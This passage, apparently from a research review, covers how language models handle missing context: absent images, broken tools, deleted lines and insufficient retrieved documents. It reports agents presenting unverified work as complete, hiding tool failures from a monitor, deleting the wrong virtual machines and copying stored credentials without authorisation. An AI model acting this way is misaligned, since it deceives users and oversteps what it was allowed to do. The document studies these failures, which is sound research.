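Language models first learn from text written by people who often knew things they didn't write down. An engineer who writes "restart the server in region A" has probably looked up the region. A model trained on many such notes learns that the region in a note is almost always right. This causes trouble when the model writes the note itself without having looked up the region.

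Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, work through the problem with a game in which an expert knows which of two boxes holds a prize. The same calculation applies to the server. Suppose it is in region A or region B with equal probability, and engineers always know which and write it down correctly. A model that copies them without knowing the region writes each letter half the time. Say it happens to write A. That A is now part of its context, and if the model treats it like an engineer's note, Bayes' rule gives

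P(server in A | note has A) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0) = 1.

This conclusion is wrong because the model's A was no better than a coin flip, so the true probability is still ½. It would be right about a real engineer's note, because an engineer would write A only if the server was there. From then on, the model behaves as if A were certain. In the game, it assigns probability 1 to finding the prize in whichever box it picks. Its entropy on the question has dropped from 1 bit to 0, although it has received no new evidence.

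The correct calculation treats the model's own output as an intervention, written do(A). An intervention sets the letter without regard to where the server is, so the letter carries no evidence about the region:

P(server in A | do(A)) = P(server in A) = ½.

The error remains even if the experts are sometimes wrong. If engineers are right 90% of the time, the model's own answer of A raises its probability for region A from 50% to 90%. Suppose the agent then reads a log that is three times as likely if the server is in region B. The probability of region A should fall from 50% to 25%. But the model starts from odds of 9 to 1, which the log reduces only to 3 to 1, or 75%, so its earlier answer outweighs the real evidence.

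Having the original record in the context prevents the error. If the model has read the configuration file, the file already establishes the region, so the model's note adds no information. In the simplest case, the model's confidence after writing its note is 1 with or without the file, but its accuracy is 1 with the file and ½ without it. Within the run that lacks the file, however, confidence rises from ½ to 1 as soon as the model writes its guess.

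The proof assumes a model that has learned the experts' behaviour exactly and treats its own words like theirs. It is a conjecture that the result explains the behaviour of current agents. The paper's opening example, in which a fast-food assistant goes back to offering cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it, is imaginary. Ortega and colleagues also show that training with the right kind of error signals can teach a system to treat its own actions as interventions. Reinforcement learning may have some of the same effect, because it exposes agents to the results of their own wrong guesses. Many tasks also contain enough clues to reveal the hidden fact, which limits the damage.

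Researchers could test this idea fairly easily by measuring an agent's confidence about a missing fact just before and just after it writes down a guess, then repeating the measurements with the same guess inserted as a colleague's note. If confidence rises equally in both cases, the model is treating its own guess as evidence from someone else.

### Why a missing line is hard to notice

A model can't report a gap that it doesn't detect. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested detection in about the easiest form possible. They gave models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks used poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. The two versions together averaged only about 5,000 tokens.

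The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model misses a deleted line or lists a line that is still there.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
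| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

The models found added text much more easily than deleted text. The researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter into the poems and code changes, about as often as they had deleted lines, and tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick. All three scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code. With deletions, and without extra reasoning, they scored 73.5, 30.2 and 32.8 on the poems. So the length of the documents and the number of changes can't explain the low scores on deletions.

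Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws information from earlier tokens. Attention compares the current position with each earlier token and takes more information from those that match. It can pick out the tokens of a line inserted into a copy of a document, but a deleted line leaves no tokens in the copy to match.

To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. A marker of ten underscores also helped, though less. These results fit the explanation but don't establish it, because a marker also shows where the gaps are and how many to look for, which would help any reader, however they process text. The role of attention is therefore still a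 hypothesis, although the difference between insertions and deletions has been measured.

Some other results suggest that models lose their place while comparing the documents. Scores were lower when fewer lines were missing, possibly because isolated gaps interrupt a model that is copying out the original, while a long gap lets it keep copying. Reasoning before answering improved the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only 7.9% on average and added about 8,000 tokens. Fu and colleagues suspect that models were rewriting the whole document to find the gaps.

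These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may score much higher. An agent that can run code could also solve the task exactly by writing a short program to compare the two files. But an agent that has lost part of its context usually has no original to compare with. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their test may overestimate how well models handle omissions in practice, because it gives them the original.

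*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) studies this harder case in models that check AI-written notes of medical consultations. In actual use, these models have no original to compare side by side with the notes. Based on its measurements, the paper concludes that detecting false additions and detecting omissions require separate tools.

The marker experiment has a practical use even if the explanation about attention is wrong. A scaffold can usually detect when it has cut a file short or when a tool has failed, and it can insert a notice of this where the missing text would have been. The model then has to read the notice, which it does well, instead of inferring that text is missing.

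### Familiar names and suppressed refusals

A model may also have a mechanism for declining to answer that doesn't work when it should. The evidence comes from interpretability research, which tries to identify what a model's internal activity represents and then changes that activity to see what happens.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked small Gemma 2 models about films, cities, songs and basketball players. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Across all four subjects, some components were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. One component responded to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" as it did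 to unknown names.

Strengthening the "unknown" component made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could also make the model refuse a question about a well-known player. Removing that component from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" component reduced them only slightly on average, though in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

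Attention accounted for part of the effect. In the Gemma models, certain attention components retrieve facts about a name and carry them to where the answer begins. These attention components gave more weight to known names, and strengthening the "unknown" component reduced this weight even for names the model knew.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) describes a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model apologised and wrote that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. The researchers traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features, internal components like those in the Gemma study. These features seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features linked to known names and known answers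 suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

Strengthening the "known" features in the question about Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes made it give replies such as "Underspecified".

The same mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. Several of the "known" features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model refuse instead. The model declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, even without this suppression.

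These interventions show that the components affect whether the models answer, but not that they are the whole explanation. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by much more than they normally vary, and strengthening the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The questions also tested what the models remembered from training, so *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of such research, lists the default refusal under the limits of a model's knowledge, separately from unclear questions and refusals for safety.

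### Could related text have the same effect?

An agent that loses a document often still has other text on the same subject. For instance, it may have lost the contract that states the notice period but still have several emails about that contract. If a familiar name can suppress a refusal without supplying the answer, related text that lacks the answer might do the same. This is a conjecture that existing experiments test only indirectly.

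The closest study of internal activity is by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions. In one, the unanswerable questions had no definite answer. In another, they came with a passage on the right subject that didn't contain the answer. In the third, they needed several documents and one was missing. The researchers measured how far each model leaned towards answering before it wrote anything:

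Δ = (score of the best token that starts an answer) − (score of the best token that starts an abstention).

A positive Δ means that the model leans towards answering. Its sign matched what the models went on to do 97.6% of the time.

On average, the models leaned towards answering (Δ was positive) on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. Yet Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.81. The models therefore contained information about which questions were unanswerable, but it didn't always lead them to abstain. They also leaned towards abstaining on about 32% of the answerable questions, so they weren't simply too willing to answer.

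Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that drive the choice between answering and abstaining. A language model processes its input in a series of layers. The parts that promoted answering were mostly in earlier layers, and those that promoted abstaining came later. Even when a model abstained, the tendency to answer grew through about the first 80% of the layers before it reversed. On the questions that models wrongly answered, the shift towards abstaining came too late or was too weak. Strengthening the parts that promoted abstaining by up to three times cut wrong answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but it raised needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%.

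This looks almost like the reverse of the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusal is the default and familiarity removes it. The two studies used different models and methods, so both descriptions could be right. Under either one, related text could plausibly make an answer more likely, by suppressing the default refusal or strengthening the early tendency to answer. But Nguyen and colleagues didn't compare the same question with and without the related passage, so their results can't show whether the passage itself made models more likely to answer.

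Search agents provide some behavioural evidence. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the passages that contained the answers to 400 questions in each of three datasets. One agent used a search method that could still return related passages. The other searched for required words, and its searches failed visibly when nothing matched. The agent with visible failures declined to answer 82.8% of the questions and gave wrong, unsupported answers to 8.3%. The other agent declined 76.7% and gave wrong, unsupported answers to 12.8%. Related passages may have discouraged refusals, but the comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of repeated failed searches, which are an explicit sign of a gap, much like the "missing line" markers in AbsenceBench.

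A direct test would be to ask each question with no document, with an unrelated document, and with a document of the same length that covers the right subject but lacks the answer. Measuring the "can't answer" features as well as the replies could show whether related text suppresses a refusal that would otherwise occur. The unrelated document serves as a control because any long text might change a model's behaviour.

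## Missing images, files and tools

The simplest test of lost context removes something the question depends on without replacing it. For example, a model asked to read a value off a missing chart should report that the chart is missing, and it has no related document to mislead it. Most such tests measure whether a model answers when it should abstain, but not whether its confidence rose.

### Training a model to admit failure

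OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), a report on safety tests released with the model, compares GPT-5 thinking with its predecessor, the reasoning model o3. In one test, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers. In another, OpenAI gave the models questions that needed web browsing, but the browsing tools were broken. A third test used coding tasks with an obstacle that no agent could overcome. OpenAI counted a response as deceptive if it misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. This definition doesn't mention intent, so it can cover an answer that just assumes the chart is there.

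| Test | o3 | GPT-5 thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Chart questions without the image, deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| Broken browsing tools, deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Impossible coding tasks, deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| AbstentionBench, recall | 0.44 | 0.53 |

AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, tests whether a model abstains when a question is underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer. GPT-5 thinking failed to abstain on 47% of such questions, which gives it a recall of 53%. Recall is the share of these questions on which a model abstains, so it doesn't measure how often the model abstains needlessly on other questions.

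OpenAI trained GPT-5 thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Scoring answers only as right or wrong would not have rewarded these admissions. Some coding tasks lacked network or hardware access, or were too large to finish. In tasks that involved tools, OpenAI disabled the tools or made them return error codes. In other tasks, it deleted important content from the user's request, as if an image had failed to arrive.

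The three tests with the largest improvements closely resemble this training. AbstentionBench resembles it less, and recall there rose by only 9 points. Training may therefore have taught the model to recognise particular kinds of broken task more than gaps in general. But AbstentionBench could also be harder, because a question with a false premise can look more complete than one about a missing chart. GPT-5 thinking differs from o3 in many other ways, so a firm conclusion would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the impossible tasks and one without.

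OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, are another reason not to expect too much carry-over. GPT-5 thinking had become much better at reporting that an image was missing, but it still rarely declined a question when it didn't have the answer. With no web access, it answered 55% correctly and 40% incorrectly, and declined about 5%. Its predecessor o3 answered 54% correctly and 46% incorrectly, and declined none. The smaller GPT-5 thinking mini declined about half of the questions, getting 22% right and 26% wrong, while its predecessor, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong.

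### Answer formats that leave no room for a gap

The missing-image problem came back four months later. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) compares GPT-5.2 thinking with GPT-5.1 thinking. This time, OpenAI separated chart questions with strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", from those with looser ones.

| Deceptive responses | GPT-5.1 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking |
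|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient format | 34.1% | 54.0% |
| Broken browsing tools | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Ordinary ChatGPT use | 7.7% | 1.6% |

OpenAI attributes part of the rise to the strict formats. A model that must answer with an integer can't report that the chart is missing, so it has to either break the format or fail to abstain as expected. GPT-5.2 usually kept to the format. The table supports this explanation, since GPT-5.2 did 35 points worse with a strict format than with a lenient one. But GPT-5.1 did equally well with both, so a strict format doesn't force a model to invent an answer. GPT-5.2 was also 20 points worse than GPT-5.1 with a lenient format, and strict formats can't explain that gap.

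GPT-5.1's 34% is also far above the 9% for GPT-5 thinking. This may not mean the newer model is worse, because the later report describes the test as measuring whether the model attempts an answer, which is a simpler criterion than deception.

Strict formats matter for agents because other software often reads their output. A program that extracts totals from invoices may accept only a number, so if an invoice fails to load, the model has no permitted way to report it. Adding a permitted value for "input missing" would let the model report the failure without breaking the format. GPT-5.2's results suggest this would help, but the lenient figure of 54% suggests it wouldn't be enough.

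An overall average would have hidden the problem, presumably because few ordinary requests refer to a missing image. Deception in ordinary use fell from 7.7% to 1.6% between the same two models, so an overseer who tracked only that figure would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was safer in this respect and been surprised by its behavior when uploads failed.

A similar explanation partly accounts for the coding result. In some tasks the request didn't match the codebase the agent was given, as if someone had opened the wrong folder. GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole missing codebase from scratch. OpenAI considers this "arguably benign", since the model made a real attempt and didn't falsely claim success. But rebuilding a codebase takes a lot of work, and it would have been better to ask where the code was.

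### Confident descriptions of absent images

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues built a broader test, Phantom-0, for the MIRAGE study mentioned at the start. It has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that range from chest X-rays and skin lesions to number plates, birds and circuit diagrams. Each question refers to an image that isn't provided. The main version adds no instructions except "Answer based on the image", which appears with questions that could make sense without a picture.

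GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned a missing image or showed any uncertainty. The "mirage rate" is the share of responses that did neither. The models tested came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The rate is slightly too broad as a measure of invented images, because a reply that avoided the question without expressing doubt would also count.

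The individual responses leave little doubt that the behaviour is real. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, "BYR 3342", and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, and both gave anatomical details to match. Gemini 3 Pro identified the same non-existent newspaper as Spanish under one setting and Chinese under another.

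Asadi and colleagues repeated the test after telling the models to base their statements "on the visual evidence in the data", a type of prompt that usually improves results when there is an image. The problem got worse, and most models described absent images without expressing any doubt 90% to 100% of the time. A developer might well add this instruction to make an agent more careful, but it would have the opposite effect whenever an upload failed.

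The models acknowledged missing images more often in their public chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces that agents use. This difference disappeared when the prompt included the false line "Number of attachments: 1". This was partly a test of false context, but a scaffold could easily make the same error by recording an attachment before checking that the file had loaded.

### Invented illness

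In medicine, what a model invents about a missing image matters as well as how often it does so. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of missing image, 200 times each: a skin mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases taken together were more common. These included heart attacks, melanoma and other cancers that would need urgent treatment.

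This result is narrower than the Phantom-0 one because it covers a single model and every prompt falsely stated that there was one attachment. The prompts also asked for a "final diagnosis" of the user's own scan, and people who ask for that are more likely than average to be ill. The model may have reproduced that pattern, or the large share of diseased cases in published medical images. Without the false attachment line, GPT-5 made the opposite error on Phantom-0. It wrote a standard radiology report on a chest X-ray that wasn't provided and reported no abnormality, which could falsely reassure someone who needs treatment.

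### Correct answers without the picture

Models can answer many questions in published image tests without the image. Asadi and colleagues gave models three such tests, MicroVQA (microscopy), MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MMMU-Pro (academic subjects), with the images removed but the instructions unchanged. The table compares accuracy with and without images. The figures without images are based on the study's counts of correct answers.

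| Model | MicroVQA | MedXpertQA-MM | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% → 43.8% | 65.5% → 43.9% | 76.0% → 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% → 44.9% | 65.9% → 49.2% | 68.0% → 49.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% → 32.1% | 77.8% → 37.9% | 81.0% → 44.6% |

Without images, accuracy fell by 17 to 40 points but stayed well above the 20% to 25% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues report that models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average across four models and six tests. They also state that accuracy without images was always greater than the gain from adding them, but their results contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them.

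This is the paired comparison needed to show that confidence stays level while accuracy falls, but it is complete only for accuracy. The prompts for the two medical tests and MMMU-Pro included the instruction "MUST select exactly one answer", so giving an answer didn't indicate confidence. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions that models wrote with and without images. This is consistent with level confidence, but they didn't quantify the comparison.

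The researchers also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On a hidden set of questions from the same source, it beat the leading image models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It must have used patterns in the wording of the questions and options. A patient's own question would rarely contain such patterns, so accuracy on these tests is a poor guide to how a model will perform when a real scan fails to load.

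### Does the model register that the image is missing?

GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three tests when it was told that the image was missing. In two sentences added to the instructions, Asadi and colleagues told the model that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess and give a reason. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better without this notice in 23 of the 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

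If the model had already been treating these questions as guesses, the notice should have made little difference. The drop suggests that a missing image alone doesn't affect the model's answers the way a written notice does. Asadi and colleagues propose that the model reasons cautiously from the text when it gets the notice, but otherwise behaves as if it had seen an image and invents a description that draws on hidden patterns in the test.

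Memory could explain some of this. Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate without images when it was told the name of the test, which suggests it had learned something about these tests in training. Imagining the picture that usually goes with a question might help a model recall the answer. If so, inventing images would improve scores on published tests, and developers who select for those scores would unintentionally favour models that invent images.

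GPT-5.1 could still have an internal signal that the image is missing, even if that signal doesn't control its reply. Similarly, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues found that models lean less towards answering when a question is unanswerable, even though many still answer. The added instructions also combined a notice that the image was missing with a request to guess, and a model told to guess may simply put in less effort. A cleaner test would use more than one model, state only that the image is missing, and record both accuracy and whether each model mentions the problem.

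### Agents that know a tool has failed

There is direct evidence that a model can recognise that its tools are broken and still hide the failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes a test called Flaky Tools, for which OpenAI reviewed cases where GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, had misled the user but a monitor reading only its reasoning had missed it. In its reasoning, the model recognised that its tools were unavailable, and it often treated the failure as temporary, considered workarounds or planned to be open about the problem. Its final response could still present unverified work as complete. Because these were cases the monitor had missed, they don't show how common the behaviour is, but they do show that better detection of gaps wouldn't solve the whole problem.

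Agents can also replace a missing item with something similar and act on it. In one incident at OpenAI, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server). The agent couldn't find their names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost. The agent acted far more confidently than its failed search justified, because it had no evidence that these were the right machines.

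In another incident, a job couldn't read its files in cloud storage. Without the user's authorisation, the agent searched hidden folders for saved login credentials, copied them to the job's machine and restarted the job. Unlike an invented result, the job's output might have been correct, but in both cases the agent should have told the user about the lost access before doing anything else.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a large improvement on a simpler test. The model receives a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. An answer from memory can pass if the model tells the user it didn't search, which is sensible because the model may well know the answer. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a slightly updated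 version of the test, GPT-5.6 Sol failed nearly 16 times as often as the newer GPT-6 Sol. Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model, failed nearly three times as often as its GPT-6 successor.

The improvement is clear, but these are only ratios, and a tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 5% to 0.5%. OpenAI ran the test without the standard instructions its products use to discourage such behaviour, so users may see fewer failures. On the other hand, Astra seems more likely to recognise a test. In a simulation of ordinary coding work, its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI doesn't give that figure for the search test, where a tool that never works might make it obvious that the task is a test.

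Astra also did better when a barrier such as an "access denied" error blocked a task, looking for another way to complete it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI advertises Astra as filling in routine gaps from context and asking a question when the answer could change the outcome. This policy is reasonable, but it depends on the model correctly judging which gaps are routine. In the virtual machine incident, the agent treated a failed search for three names as a gap it could fill by itself.

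### How far training has solved the problem

One reply to these findings is that inventing missing inputs is an ordinary defect that developers can train away. The fall from 87% with o3 to 9% with GPT-5 thinking is good evidence for this, as are the later results on broken search tools.

Yet MIRAGE appeared in March 2026, after that drop, and tested GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 among other models. Its results conflict with OpenAI's less than they seem to. The figure of more than 60% is an average over models from three companies, not GPT-5's own rate. OpenAI tested chart questions with reasoning switched on, while MIRAGE used many more kinds of image and ran some models with little or no reasoning. MIRAGE also counted any response that showed no doubt, a looser criterion than deception. Even so, GPT-5's report on the absent chest X-ray is the kind of response its training was meant to prevent.

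The improvements also don't reliably persist in later models or extend to other kinds of missing input. GPT-5.2 became much worse at reporting missing images but stayed the same on broken browsing tools, so we can't infer from Astra's result with a search tool how it would handle a failed image upload. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 sought much less context than GPT-5.2 in health conversations and was worse at asking when information might be missing. Its score on the relevant part of the test still rose from 94.5% to 96.6% because it was more precise when it already had enough context.

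An overseer therefore has reason to repeat these tests on every new model, with the file types, tools and output formats the agent will use. Each test also needs a matching run with the input present, to check whether the agent wrongly reports it missing.

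## Retrieved documents that are absent, incomplete or irrelevant

When a search finds no good match, most search tools still return the closest passages they have, whereas a failed image upload leaves nothing in its place. An agent looking for one supplier's contract may therefore receive another supplier's, in the expected format.

### How a search fails without an error message

A RAG pipeline works in a few steps.

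1. In advance, the scaffold splits a collection of documents into passages and computes an embedding for each one, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. When a question arrives, a program called the retriever selects the k passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. Some retrievers match words instead.
3. Many pipelines add a reranker, a slower model that compares each selected passage with the question and puts the most promising ones first.
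4. The scaffold trims the passages to a token limit and places them in the context with the question.
5. The model writes an answer.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, write the second step as R(q, D) = {p₁, …, p_k}, where q is the question, D the collection and R the retriever. In this form the retriever always returns k passages, so its output can't show that the collection contains nothing suitable.

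Any step of retrieval can fail unnoticed. The collection may lack the document. A table split across two passages may lose its column headings, so Joren, Zhang and colleagues repeated the headings in each piece in *Sufficient Context* (2024). Trimming the retrieved text can also remove the answer. On two of the paper's three question sets, fewer contexts contained enough information with a 2,000-token limit than with a 6,000-token limit.

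The collection may also be out of date. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) had six models search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia instead of a 2025 copy. Accuracy on answerable questions hardly changed (71.4% to 71.1%), so not many of the questions can have depended on recent facts. The models declined unanswerable questions slightly less often with the old copy (47.9%, down from 50.2%), so it did not make them more cautious.

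### When a context is sufficient

Joren and colleagues wanted to know whether models err because they misuse documents that contain the answer or because the documents don't contain it. They call a context sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. A context is insufficient if the information is missing, inconclusive or contradictory. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't settle which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the context adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

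This definition doesn't refer to the correct answer, so an overseer can apply it while an agent is working, before anyone knows that answer. For the same reason, a false document can be sufficient, a problem covered in the next section.

A relevant passage may still be insufficient to answer a question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates this with a question about the "404" error for missing web pages. The question is which laboratory contained Room 404, and its premise is that the error was named after that room. The table adapts this example to four conditions.

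| Condition | What the model reads with the question |
|---|---|
| No documents | Nothing |
| Irrelevant documents | A passage about the rules of poker |
| Incomplete documents | A passage explaining what a 404 error means and why it occurs |
| Sufficient documents | A passage placing Room 404 at CERN, the physics laboratory |

Joren and colleagues count both irrelevant and incomplete documents as insufficient. Other researchers use "irrelevant" for anything from random text to the top results of a search that missed the answer. This explains some apparent conflicts between their findings.

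### What models do when the context is insufficient

Joren and colleagues used three sets of questions. FreshQA has questions whose answers change over time, with web pages chosen by hand. Musique has questions that combine two to four facts, and HotpotQA has questions about Wikipedia, for which the researchers retrieved five passages each. A language model judged 77.4% of the FreshQA contexts sufficient, and about 44% of the contexts for the other two sets, using a method covered in a later section. The table gives the accuracy of the models tested, all from 2024, first with sufficient and then with insufficient context.

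| Model | FreshQA | Musique | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1% → 41.2% | 83.4% → 49.5% | 67.5% → 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 89.1% → 44.1% | 83.4% → 61.4% | 71.9% → 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% → 33.3% | 74.0% → 40.4% | 66.7% → 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5% → 6.9% | 23.3% → 10.1% | 64.1% → 37.9% |

The remaining responses were either abstentions or wrong answers. Joren and colleagues report that models with insufficient context tended to give wrong answers more often than they abstained, especially on questions that combine several facts. But on 115 difficult questions that the researchers had people label by hand, models with insufficient context abstained more often than they gave wrong answers.

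| Model | Sufficient: right / abstained / wrong | Insufficient: right / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 1.6% / 14.3% | 9.6% / 50.0% / 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 4.8% / 12.7% | 23.1% / 61.5% / 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 11.1% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 53.8% / 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% / 3.2% / 25.4% | 9.6% / 55.8% / 34.6% |

Only 52 of these questions had insufficient context, so each one moves the result by about two percentage points. Even so, all four models abstained at least half the time. Whether models usually abstain or guess seems to depend a good deal on the questions.

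Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less when given documents. The rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers suggest that any added text may make a model more confident, but these figures are weak evidence for that. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where more than three quarters of the contexts were sufficient to answer the question, so most of those abstentions ought to have disappeared. Abstention rates also measure only behaviour, so they can't establish that confidence rose.

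### Checking the rise from 10.2% to 66.1%

Rashtchian and Juan, who worked on the same study, report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. The two percentages appear to cover different questions. In the breakdown by Joren and colleagues, the results without documents cover the whole question set, while the results for insufficient context cover only the questions whose documents were insufficient, and those questions may be harder.

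Suppose every wrong answer Gemma gave without documents was on a question with insufficient context. If the figures come from Musique, where 55.4% of contexts were insufficient, the error rate on those questions without documents would be 10.2 / 55.4, or about 18%. It would be much the same on HotpotQA, and about 45% on FreshQA, where only 22.6% of contexts were insufficient. So wrong answers on the same questions rose by at least 21 percentage points, and probably by much more.

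The rise is therefore a real change in Gemma's behaviour. The model began answering where it should have abstained, but nobody measured whether its confidence went up.

Not all models respond to documents this way. Mistral 7B, a smaller model, gave wrong answers to 63.6% of Musique questions without documents and 59.4% with them. On HotpotQA, the rate fell from 60.4% to 44.2%. The figures with documents include sufficient contexts, which helped lower the rates, but the results still show that a model can guess just as freely without documents.

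Joren and colleagues tried to train Mistral to abstain by changing the answer to "I don't know" in 400 of 2,000 training examples. Its abstention rate on Musique instead fell from 11.8% to 2.2% when the changed examples had insufficient context, and to 1.2% when they were chosen at random. The other 1,600 examples still trained it to give a definite answer, which may have outweighed the effect of the 400.

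### Right answers from insufficient documents

Joren and colleagues found that the best models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient, close to the 33% to 61% in the accuracy table. The researchers think memory accounts for most of these correct answers. GPT-4o, for example, answered 48% of HotpotQA questions correctly with no documents. But many correct answers remained after the researchers removed the questions that a model could answer without documents.

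Some of the rest were lucky guesses. A model has an even chance on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the United States will have a total eclipse this year, and a fair chance when choosing which of two bands has more members. Some questions were ambiguous, and the model picked the intended meaning.

In other cases the documents supplied part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. One question was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, which a model could fill in from its training. The automatic rater also made mistakes, so some contexts it marked as insufficient may have been adequate.

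On the hand-labelled questions, which depended more heavily on the documents, the same four models were right only 10% to 23% of the time with insufficient context. The higher range therefore reflects the usual question sets as much as the models.

A scaffold that blocked every answer based on insufficient context would discard many right ones, including 61% of GPT-4o's responses to those Musique questions. Whether that is acceptable depends on the task. It would be a drawback for someone who wants trivia answers, but someone who needs a notice period from the actual contract should probably accept the loss, because a remembered or guessed figure is no substitute even when it is right.

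### Refusing what the model knows

Documents can also stop a model from giving an answer it knows. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama models in English and Qwen models in Chinese, mostly with about 7 billion parameters. They asked the models short factual questions with no documents, with ten irrelevant documents, and with one document containing the answer among nine irrelevant ones. The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, calculated from the study's accuracy and refusal rates.

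| Documents | Right | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 2.7% | 57.3% |
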